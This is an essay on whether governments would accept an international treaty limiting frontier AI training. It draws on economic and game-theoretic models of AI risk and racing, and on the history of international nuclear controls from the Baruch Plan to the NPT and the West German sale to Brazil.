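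*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, attributes the different outcomes of the two climate and ozone treaties to what each offered the United States. Its estimates put the American benefits of the Montreal Protocol at about $3.6 trillion and the costs at $21 billion. The benefits would have been more than $1 trillion even if no other country had acted, so the United States would still have gained by acting alone. For Kyoto, the estimated cost to the United States was $325 billion and the estimated benefit was $12 billion.

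Britain, by contrast, was reluctant to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases (Orszag and Dinan 2008, *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*). A general American dislike of treaties, or British enthusiasm for them, would not explain this pattern.

Still, these are only two treaties, and politicians may have used the estimates to justify decisions they had made for other reasons. Magraw (2008) objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change and that far more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, so its success does not show that low costs were enough.

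Frontier AI looks more like the Kyoto case in that a company barred from training better models has only its existing ones to sell, whereas chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up. The expected benefit of an agreement is also much more disputed than it was for ozone.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year but also kills everyone with probability δ each year. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, society should keep using the AI as long as

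δ × v < g.

He sets g at 10 per cent and v at 6. With δ at 1 per cent, society should continue until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent risk and consumption 57 per cent higher. With δ at 2 per cent, it should stop at once in both cases.

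A second model treats the risk as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
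| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In this model, a cautious society would accept little risk even for unlimited wealth, but a great deal for longer lives, because extra years do not lose their value as extra consumption does. A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, strengthens both results. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, lowering the rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if the death rate halves.

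Longer lives matter even more in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it at once then lengthens the average life unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds

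1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Waiting can still pay, because safety research lowers the risk. If p is the initial risk, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay in years is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives a delay of about nine years for an initial risk of 50 per cent, eight months for 20 per cent, and none below about 19 per cent. The delay is longer if people value distant years less or dislike gambling with their lifespan, and shorter if life after the launch would also be much better. People who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable.

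In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best choice is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can study the actual system. This supports a short halt before deployment much more than a decades-long ban on frontier training. But he also finds that people should wait longer if medicine greatly reduces mortality without superintelligence, so a treaty with broad exemptions for medical AI might weaken his case against a long ban.

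The timing of a pause is also in dispute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during which compute keeps growing, so a lab passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster once the pause ends. It finds that a 12-month pause lowers total risk in its scenario only if it starts before about month 13, because a later pause keeps a more dangerous model in use for too long. Bostrom favours late pauses because he expects safety research to advance fastest then.

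Bostrom leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction a much larger loss. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, rejects the case for haste even when he considers only his own survival. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that, at 58, he fears AI may kill him before he is 65.

### When rivals can cheat

Jones and Bostrom imagine a single decision-maker, but a state must also consider what its rivals will do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that each choose to race or pause. Racing is faster, but if the racer wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe for both. Whether they race depends on how bad each side thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

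Suppose that two rival states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and relative ability largely decides who wins. The formulas then give two thresholds for how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is. If it is at least 1.6 times as bad, each state prefers to keep pausing while the other does. Only above 8.9 times would a state pause while its rival raced. Between the thresholds, both would be better off pausing, but each needs to trust the other to do so. If the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, the lower threshold falls to 0.8.

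In this model, "pausing" means developing with the greatest possible care. When one competitor has a clear lead, the laggard is the main obstacle to an agreement, because the leader can pause and still expect to win. But a treaty that froze the frontier or gave it to an international body would take away the leader's chance to win.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the decision to enter a treaty separately. A state might refuse to join if it expected to win outside the treaty and saw little danger, but even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join. The state that is behind could also offer concessions.

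*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the cost of detecting cheating. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. The difference, 1.5, is the most that either would pay for monitoring. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 per cent.

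The time available to detect a secret programme shrinks during the pause because both sides keep adding chips, so a programme that starts later can catch up sooner. In Gan's scenario, a follower that starts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to overtake the frozen leader, but one that starts two years later needs less than six. Faster detection costs more, and after about 19 months it costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up so quickly that no agreement could start at the original monitoring cost.

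Greater fear of catastrophe does not always make an agreement more likely. If a race would very probably end in catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating might prefer to keep waiting, and the rival, knowing this, would have less reason to comply. When Gan uses the 80 per cent risk from his scenario, an agreement becomes possible only after six months of safety research and lasts until about month 10. When he uses a much lower risk, the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

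### Guessed inputs

None of these models can predict whether a particular state will accept an agreement. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys in which AI researchers disagree widely. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers.

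The guesses matter because modest changes to them can reverse the answer. Doubling Jones's yearly risk changes the best policy for a society with γ at 1 from forty years of AI to none. Errors in the calculations can also reverse the answer. In *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to cover pauses, and he later found that a coding error had hidden cases in which some pause was best. The models can identify the beliefs that would make a state accept an agreement. They show, for instance, that a government expecting AI to double lifespans could rationally accept risks that another would find outrageous.

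They also treat a state as one person who weighs national gains and losses. In practice, the losses from a line at the frontier would fall heavily on a few companies and their lenders, while any reduction in risk would be spread thinly over everyone. The companies therefore have more reason to lobby than the average voter does. Roussel and colleagues add that elections give governments short-term aims that can conflict with the national interest. Costs may thus prevent an agreement even when the inequality favours one.

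### Whether delay makes acceptance harder

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that restraint will become more costly the longer governments wait. He expects economies, armed forces and private lives to depend more on AI, and investors to have put more money into projects that need better models, as Anthropic's long-term computing commitments already do. He also expects AI companies to have more money and influence to oppose limits, and perhaps persuasive AI systems to help them.

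Enforcement would also become more intrusive as better algorithms made smaller clusters dangerous. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody could prove that the developer had deleted every copy. States would then have to monitor inference too, which the current drafts mostly leave open. If they did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch chips off.

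In the worked example, suppose delay raised the leading state's forgone income from 150 to 200. The agreement would then have to lower the risk of extinction by almost 1.1 percentage points, instead of just under 0.9, for that state to accept it.

The perceived benefits of an agreement may rise as well. Roussel and colleagues think they already have, citing the expert warnings of 2023, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. These steps cost governments very little compared with a ban on frontier training, so they are weak evidence that any state would accept one. Barnett himself accepts that job losses or misuse of AI could turn the public against further development. A serious accident could change opinion much faster than investment accumulates. If it convinced the leading state that an agreement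 would lower the risk by two points, R would rise from 240 to 480 and outweigh any plausible growth in forgone income.

Bostrom warns that acting early also carries a political risk, because people who don't yet see the need for a pause may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one. Barnett replies, in effect, that nobody will be able to identify the last safe moment in advance. He thinks company influence can be reversed and society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. If the harm that persuades voters comes from a model that anyone can download, they may demand a ban that inspectors can no longer enforce.

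## The nuclear record, 1946 to 1957: refusals of international ownership

The economic models include lost autonomy as a cost of joining an agreement, but they cannot be used to estimate its size. The early history of atomic energy gives some evidence, because governments had to decide about international ownership before they had much of an atomic industry to lose. No reactor supplied a public grid until 1954, when one started at Obninsk, near Moscow. A government that accepted international ownership in 1946 would have given up little current income, so a refusal must have had other grounds. The main exception was uranium mining, which was already a business. Mine owners objected before any foreign government had seen an American proposal.

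### How the Acheson–Lilienthal proposal became the Baruch Plan

President Truman needed someone the Senate trusted to present American policy to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, so he named Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing, once Baruch had assured the committee in writing that he would agree to nothing without the consent of Congress. Baruch did not intend to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and brought his own advisers, among them the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining executive Fred Searls. The members of Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board declined to continue in those groups under him, partly so that they could criticise his policies.

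The board had reserved uranium mining for the international authority because an inspector at a mine cannot tell what the owner intends to do with the ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, explains that if only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the agreement, and nobody has to prove a warlike purpose. The idea assumed that uranium was scarce and occurred in few kinds of rock, so that one authority could keep track of it all.

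Searls doubted that any authority could manage all the world's deposits. Mining company representatives also sought out Baruch, and one executive warned him that an international administration would upset wages and be extremely hard to run with staff of so many nationalities. Hancock thought international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. He added that some countries' economies depended on mines that produced uranium as a by-product, and that those countries would never hand the mines over. He preferred inspection, but Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept a system that relied mainly on it. The two men did not settle the matter.

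Baruch sided with his advisers. The plan he presented on June 14, 1946 gave the authority "dominion" over raw materials, a word vague enough to allow different arrangements in different places. A later American memorandum explained that the authority would own all uranium and thorium once it was produced, while mines would stay in national or private hands, subject to the authority's controls. The UN commission's first report followed this approach and did not require international ownership of mines or unmined ore.

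Searls was right about the geology, so this was not simply a victory of profit over security. In the following years prospectors found uranium in many places where nobody had expected it in 1946, and an authority that owned every mine would have had a far larger job than the board imagined. But the objections concerned only the part of the plan that affected private owners. The US government already owned the American enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and Baruch kept international ownership for those. *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock's note of a talk at Baruch's home on April 5, records that Oppenheimer thought it fortunate that there were "no vested interests outside of our own".

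Other changes made the plan stricter for foreign governments. The board had thought that states could safely run power reactors on denatured fuel. On April 9, within weeks of the report's publication, its scientific advisers warned in a press release that denaturing would not always prevent someone from making a bomb. Building a plant to reverse the process and treating enough uranium for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or much less if the plant already existed. Baruch told the UN that the public overestimated denaturing, and he put more weight on licensing and inspecting the work that stayed under national control.

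Baruch also added a clause under which a state that broke the agreement would face sanctions, possibly war, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed this as unworkable. They saw international control as a warning system that would give other states about a year to react if one state seized the plants on its territory. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months and persuaded Truman to accept his clause.

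### The Soviet objection to a Western majority

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19 with a proposal that reversed the order of the American plan. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Committees would then work out how to share scientific information and how to check compliance. The proposal did not require states to hand over any mines, plants or reactors. In July he rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts" and called inspection irreconcilable with the sovereignty of states.

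Gromyko made his economic argument most clearly on March 5, 1947, when the Security Council discussed the commission's first report. The speech is in the UN Security Council's *Security Council official records, 2nd year* (1947), and a newspaper article of the time, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, summarises it. He argued that an authority that owned and managed atomic plants would make decisions about a country's industry by majority vote. He expected that majority to be unfriendly to the Soviet Union, and he would not let it interfere in the Soviet economy. He mocked international management by suggesting that countries would end up dividing the profits according to their shareholdings.

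The voting record gave him good reason to expect a hostile majority. Ten of the commission's twelve members had approved the first report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Ten also approved the second report in September 1947, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. If an atomic authority had divided in the same way, the Soviet Union would have lost every vote on where to build a reactor on its own soil. If it had then built one anyway, Baruch's clause would have prevented it from vetoing the punishment.

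The majority acknowledged in its third report that states would have to give up the "traditional" practice of exploiting these resources for private or national advantage. The authority's inspectors would have had the right to enter every member country and travel there without hindrance from national or local officials. Both were larger demands on the Soviet government, which ran its whole economy by central plan and let hardly any foreigners travel, than on the United States. Hancock noted that Oppenheimer already thought before the talks began that the scheme was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system", and that Washington should make an honourable offer and see whether the Russians wished to cooperate.

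### Production quotas

In its second report, the majority tried to address the fear of arbitrary decisions. The authority would own dangerous plants and nuclear fuel as a trustee for all the member states, and it would need a government's agreement on where to put a plant in that country. It would have no say over how plants and stockpiles were divided among countries, because that affected the security of the world. The treaty itself would set the quotas.

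The majority wanted to use the quotas to spread out plants and stockpiles, so that no state could gain a military advantage by seizing those within its reach. An international plant still stands on some country's territory, and that country's army could seize it. A state with most of the world's enrichment capacity within its borders could expel the international staff and gain a long lead in making bombs.

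A share chosen for that purpose may not match what a country's industry wants. If dangerous plants and safe reactors generated about equal amounts of power, as the 1946 board expected, a country with a quota of one million kilowatts of dangerous plant could support about another million kilowatts of safe reactors, for a total of about two million. To reach five million, it would need a quota of two and a half million. Other governments would have to accept the increase and would probably want more plants themselves to keep the balance. The country could instead ask the authority for fuel made abroad, but then it would depend on the authority's goodwill.

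Quotas made the Soviet objection stronger. If the authority had been free to set each country's production, a Western majority might have kept Soviet production low. Fixing the amounts in a treaty removed that danger but set a ceiling the Soviet Union could not lift without the consent of the same Western governments. A country that expected to grow quickly had more to fear from a fixed ceiling than one that already had ample power. The ceiling would also have come into force before anyone knew what atomic power would be worth.

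### How much the industrial objection explains

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. Mistrust between the two powers had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 American officials had given up whatever hope they had of international control. On this reading, a plan without international ownership or quotas would also have failed.

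The talks mostly bear this out. Inspection was the obvious alternative to ownership, and Gromyko had rejected it in 1946. The Soviet Union later accepted periodic visits, but only to plants that a government had declared. Its position included almost no safeguards against secret plants and ruled out inspectors who stayed in the country. The historian Adam Ulam thought the Soviet leaders particularly wanted to hide how weak the war had left them. If so, foreign inspectors would have been unwelcome even if they had never interfered with a factory.

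The two sides also disagreed about the order of events, which Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on the negotiations at the State Department, thought was perhaps the most fundamental obstacle. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls set up afterwards. The United States would destroy its bombs only when the controls were working, and it never gave a date for this. Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The bomb became increasingly important to Washington because American forces had shrunk quickly after the war while the Soviet Union kept large armies.

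American secrecy did further damage. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred officials from exchanging information about industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. The Soviet delegate on the commission's scientific committee called the committee's conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because they rested on the limited facts that the Americans had released. After eighteen months of talks, the Soviet Union blamed their failure chiefly on American opposition and on the American belief that the monopoly would last. Some American officials did expect it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, though the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant estimated three or four.

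The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb. Its physicists started their first reactor in December 1946, five days before the UN commission voted on its first report, and tested a bomb in August 1949. A government building a bomb had reason to refuse any plan that would take away its reactors, whatever it thought about electricity. The industrial objection cannot really be separated from this military one, because a reactor that makes power also makes plutonium, so when Gromyko defended the right to build atomic plants without foreign permission, he was also defending the bomb programme.

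The objection was probably sincere all the same. The Soviet Union did not trust the majority with its weapons, so it is unlikely to have trusted the majority with its power supply. But it was never offered an otherwise acceptable agreement, so its refusal does not show that a government would reject one to protect its industry. It does show that a government may refuse even when it has no existing industry to protect. The commission reported an impasse in May 1948, and the General Assembly agreed to suspend its work in November 1949.

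### India and the IAEA's power over plutonium

The next international scheme, which President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953, required much less of governments. An agency would receive nuclear material from the countries that had it and make it available for peaceful work elsewhere. Governments would keep their mines, plants and any bombs they had. The agency would set conditions only for governments that sought its help or chose to put their work under its safeguards. It became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute 81 countries negotiated in New York in the autumn of 1956.

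One article of the draft would have given the agency power over plutonium that a country separated from the spent fuel of a reactor the agency had helped to supply. The country could keep only as much as the agency allowed for particular peaceful uses, and had to place the rest in the agency's custody. The purpose was to stop a state from stockpiling plutonium under safeguards and then turning it into bombs within weeks.

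Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, opposed this provision. India had little uranium but a great deal of thorium, which cannot fuel a reactor by itself. Bhabha planned to burn natural uranium first, use the resulting plutonium in a second generation of reactors, and work towards a third generation that would run on thorium. If the agency decided how much plutonium India could hold, it would also decide when India could move to the second generation. Bhabha claimed that every state had a right to produce and hold the material its peaceful power programme needed, and he warned that the agency could use its powers to interfere in the economies of the countries it helped.

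He also objected that the burden of the agency's controls would fall on poorer countries and not on the states with bombs. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could make their own nuclear material and would never need to ask the agency for any. The same complaint recurred in later disputes over the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The conference kept the article but changed who decided. Under Article XII of the final statute, the state names the research and the reactors, "existing or under construction", in which it wants to use its plutonium under safeguards. The agency may require the state to deposit only what is left over. If the state later asks for the deposit back for a peaceful use on the same terms, the agency must return it promptly. The agency may also approve the method of reprocessing, but only to make sure nobody diverts material to military purposes.

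India got part of what it wanted. Plutonium meant for a reactor that was still only on paper would count as surplus, so India could not stockpile fuel for Bhabha's second generation of reactors years ahead, outside the agency's reach. But a country that deposited plutonium kept its claim to it, and the agency lost the authority to judge whether a nuclear power programme was sensible. Even this weaker rule hardly mattered in practice, because the agency never built up a store of surplus plutonium, and most countries that wanted reactors and fuel got them directly from the United States or another supplier.

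Delegates argued mainly over whose permission a state would need, and money played a small part. India had no power reactors in 1956 and no plutonium to surrender, so the final text would have cost it little more than the draft. Unlike Gromyko, Bhabha was negotiating over a system his government wanted to join, and he accepted inspection and a duty to deposit surplus material once India could choose its own reactors. India's case is therefore better evidence than the Soviet one of what a government may concede when it sees some benefit in an agreement.

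### Common ownership in Euratom

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany did agree to common ownership when they signed the treaty founding the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in March 1957. Article 86 makes plutonium, enriched uranium and other "special fissile materials" the property of the Community, whether a member state produces or imports them. The treaty also set up a Supply Agency with the first option on ores and fuels produced in member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. As written, these terms resemble the international ownership that the Soviet Union had refused ten years earlier.

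The next article removes most of the effect of that ownership by giving whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and the treaty's other obligations. An electricity company can put enriched uranium that belongs to the Community into its reactor, run the reactor as it likes and sell the power. The Community keeps an account of the material's value and charges it to the holder. Unlike Baruch's proposed authority, it cannot decide where the next plant should stand or how much fuel a country may make.

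Common ownership is also limited to material under Euratom's safeguards, which exclude material set aside for defence. France was then preparing to build a bomb and would not have signed without that exclusion. West German ministers and industrialists disliked public ownership of any kind, though it looked less radical then than it does now. The United States kept its own fissile material in federal ownership until 1964.

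The supply monopoly weakened further in practice. When the Supply Agency began work in 1960, uranium was plentiful, and the Agency adopted a simplified procedure under which buyers and sellers negotiated directly and sent it the contract to sign. The treaty provided for a review of the supply rules after seven years. When the members failed to agree on new ones, the French government treated the old rules as lapsed, and its atomic energy commission made contracts without the Agency. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that the rules were still in force.

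In the 1990s the Agency did use its power over contracts to limit purchases of cheap uranium from the former Soviet republics. A German power company that wanted to buy more challenged the Agency, but the European courts upheld its decision. Companies therefore bore a commercial cost because an international body had decided against them. But the Agency was managing dependence on foreign suppliers, and it left the company free to run its power station.

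### Ownership and the right to decide

Governments in these negotiations cared less about who held legal title than about who would make later decisions about use and growth. Euratom's members gave up title to their fuel but kept the use of it. India accepted a duty to deposit plutonium once it could choose which reactors would be supplied first. The Soviet Union stood to lose title, use and future growth together, to states it regarded as enemies. Trust mattered as much as the terms, since Euratom's six members were close partners and all were in a military alliance with the United States by 1955, when West Germany joined. The same treaty might have failed between the United States and the Soviet Union.

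Existing income mattered most clearly in the argument about mines, whose owners had a business to protect and easy access to the man writing the proposal. They got what they wanted before the talks opened. Frontier AI is more like the mines than the wartime bomb plants in this respect. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, when its economic value was unclear, whereas private companies lead in AI and already sell it around the world. A government that proposed to reserve frontier training for international control would therefore face objections from its own companies first, and would still have to deal with foreign governments that feared a hostile majority.

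An international body could copy Euratom and legally own the most advanced models while its members decided how to use them. The French case suggests that this might do little to restrain a determined state. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, two years after the Euratom treaty came into force, using plutonium that the Community did not own.

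## The nuclear record, 1967 to 1980: the defence of national fuel-cycle rights

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on July 1, 1968, left mines, plants and fuel under national control, unlike the 1946 plan for international ownership. It reserved only nuclear explosives, which the five states that had exploded one before 1967 could keep. Every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons and open all its civil nuclear work to IAEA inspectors. Several states that would have to renounce weapons already had nuclear companies hoping to export, so they had more business to lose than most governments had in 1946.

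### What West Germany, Japan and Italy demanded

These three governments were willing to give up the bomb, but not their place in the civil nuclear industry. The French nuclear official Bertrand Goldschmidt writes in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that they feared the nuclear powers would escape compulsory inspection, that those powers' civil industries might profit from military research, and that foreign inspectors might carry off industrial secrets. Until then, countries had accepted inspection in exchange for a reactor or fuel from abroad. Under the treaty, they would have to accept it everywhere and permanently, as well as give up weapons.

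Their main condition became Article IV. It recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they respect the ban on weapons. It does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. As Goldschmidt sums up the usual reading, the treaty forbids a nuclear explosion and allows everything else, including the steps that yield bomb material. West Germany acted on this reading in 1970. In March, the month the treaty came into force, it agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium jointly, and it also started up a pilot plutonium plant that year.

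According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of declassified papers, a State Department analyst warned before the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was final that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then leave the treaty and quickly build a bomb. Members may withdraw on three months' notice.

The treaty reserved one civil activity, the use of nuclear explosions for peaceful work such as excavation. American and Soviet experts agreed that no technical feature separates such a device from a bomb. India and Brazil objected strongly, because both superpowers were then promoting the method. President Johnson said the ban would impose no "technological penalty", since the United States would supply explosions to other members on equal terms. Members never used the service, and the United States ended its own civil tests in 1973,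 so the states that gave up this right lost very little.

Johnson responded to the fear of espionage on December 2, 1967 by offering to put American nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards, except those of direct importance to national security. President Carter later explained that the offer was meant to show that inspection would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. Britain made a similar offer, and the Soviet Union refused. Goldschmidt compares the two volunteers to a traveller who may choose which suitcase customs officers open. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that all the treaty's nuclear-weapon states eventually made similar voluntary agreements, but finds that political and economic realities compromised the equality Johnson had promised.

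Despite the concessions, West Germany, Italy and Japan ratified the treaty only in 1975 and 1976, after long parliamentary debates about commercial freedom. France, a competitor outside the treaty, removed one of the last obstacles in 1975 by promising to follow the treaty's export rules. Part of the German nuclear industry had wanted to join much earlier. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) cites a 1969 trade magazine's prediction that delay would hurt German competitiveness far more than signing would, because other countries might restrict sales of nuclear materials to a state outside the treaty.

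### How the inspection rules protect companies

The treaty left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA, modelled on the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Under this model, inspectors must avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development and must take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. They may ask only for the minimum information they need. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, they must study the design documents on the state's premises and leave them there. A state can object to a particular inspector, and the agency must then propose another.

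On routine visits, inspectors may enter only agreed "strategic points", where they can measure the flow of material. A state may also ask the agency to measure only what enters and leaves a secret process step, without observing the step itself. Mines and ore-processing plants, which the 1946 board had wanted to reserve, are exempt from these safeguards.

The IAEA model even caps the time that inspectors can spend on routine visits. It allows a sixth of a person-year for each reactor, or 50 working days. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly limit is

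30 × √E person-days,

where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For plutonium these are ordinary kilograms. The limit never falls below 450 days. A plant that separated 1,600 kilograms of plutonium a year could therefore receive up to 1,200 days of inspection. A plant four times as large could receive only twice as much, although it would handle four times as much bomb material.

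Inspectors could request a special inspection elsewhere, but they had to consult the state first. The system was therefore good at checking declared material but bad at detecting undeclared plants. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly worked on enrichment, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had visited regularly.

Giving AI developers the same protection would be harder. A nuclear inspector can learn a lot by weighing and sampling material without knowing how a machine works, but the code and data an AI inspector would review are often the commercial secret itself.

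### Doubts about American fuel

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The US government concluded that the treaty allowed too much as civil work, and began to press other exporters to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

The United States did so just as its customers were losing confidence in American fuel. It had been selling nearly all the enriched uranium used outside the communist countries. In the summer of 1974 its Atomic Energy Commission, having promised all the output it could foresee, stopped signing new contracts and made some existing ones conditional, including those for two planned Brazilian reactors. The cause was a shortage of capacity, unrelated to India, but foreign electricity companies saw that one decision in Washington could leave a reactor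 without fuel.

Two European groups were already preparing to compete. Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German venture, used centrifuges, which spin uranium at high speed to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Bandarra adds that the venture gave West Germany a way around a 1954 agreement that forbade enrichment on German soil. Eurodif, which France set up with several partners in 1973, built a much larger plant at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. That plant began production in 1979 and could eventually supply about 90 large reactors.

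Both groups existed before the American shortage, so the shortage cannot have been the original reason for forming them. But it strengthened the case for building on a large scale, since buyers now wanted a second source. Once the European plants were running, a threat to withhold American fuel was much less effective.

Brazil drew a similar conclusion about technology. It had first approached the American company Westinghouse, which could not export the complete fuel cycle. The State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* blames repeated American refusals to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology for encouraging Brazil to choose an unproven German process.

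### West Germany's sale to Brazil

On June 27, 1975, West Germany agreed to help Brazil build up to eight power reactors over fifteen years, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Hilfrich (2014), in *Roots of Animosity*, calls it the first agreement to supply a developing country with a full fuel cycle. It was worth about 12 billion marks, then roughly $5 billion, and was the largest export deal West Germany had made. Supporters expected it to create more than 100,000 jobs over the fifteen years. Domestic orders made up only about 40 per cent of the West German nuclear industry's business, so it needed foreign customers.

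Before the signing, President Ford's officials asked the Germans to wait until the main exporting countries had agreed on common rules. In March 1975 Fred Iklé, head of the American arms control agency, pointed out that the United States had more than fifty reactors but no working reprocessing plant. According to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, he doubted that such a plant made economic sense for Brazil and suggested that this should raise questions about Brazil's motives.

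The German government went ahead but negotiated IAEA safeguards on everything it supplied. Because Brazil had not joined the treaty, German ministers presented the safeguards as a gain for non-proliferation. American officials replied that Brazil could copy the technology in plants that were not under safeguards. Hellmuth Roth, the German foreign ministry's disarmament specialist, had made much the same criticism in a memorandum that called the official argument a "self-delusion", but his superiors set it aside.

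Carter, who took office in January 1977, wanted the enrichment and reprocessing plants removed from the deal and offered Brazil a guaranteed supply of enriched uranium instead. Peter Hermes, the chief German negotiator, answered that recent American deliveries had been late and that the offer would compete with fuel Urenco planned to sell. Brazil's foreign minister rejected the offer because it would put his country in a "permanent position of dependence", which reliable deliveries would not have changed.

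The offer was also incomplete, because a country that accepted American uranium would still have had to find somewhere to put its waste. At a summit in London in May, Carter dismissed the idea of the United States storing other countries' spent fuel as impractical. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, concluded that the United States could not replace a full fuel cycle.

By then both leaders had made the matter one of prestige. Schmidt had at first privately accepted a delay in transferring the plant designs, and had admitted that political considerations might force him to give way. After press leaks and public American demands, he said he would lose face before parliament and industry if he did not carry out the agreement. He approved the transfer in time for it to take place before Carter announced his new nuclear policy on April 7.

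In June, however, West Germany renounced any further exports of reprocessing plants and quietly dropped a similar plan for Iran. France had announced a halt to new exports of such plants the previous December and later abandoned a sale to Pakistan. Hilfrich finds that French officials also had a commercial reason, since France could earn more by reprocessing foreign fuel in its own plants than by helping customers become competitors. Washington thus got more from asking exporters to stop future sales than from asking them to cancel a signed contract. Some exporters lost little by agreeing, and France may even have profited.

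The dispute also spread to Urenco, where the Dutch government demanded stricter conditions for supplying Brazil. Schmidt decided that West Germany needed its own enrichment plant, which opened at Gronau in 1985. A partner's veto over a shared project had encouraged West Germany to build a national plant, much as American restrictions had encouraged European countries to build shared ones.

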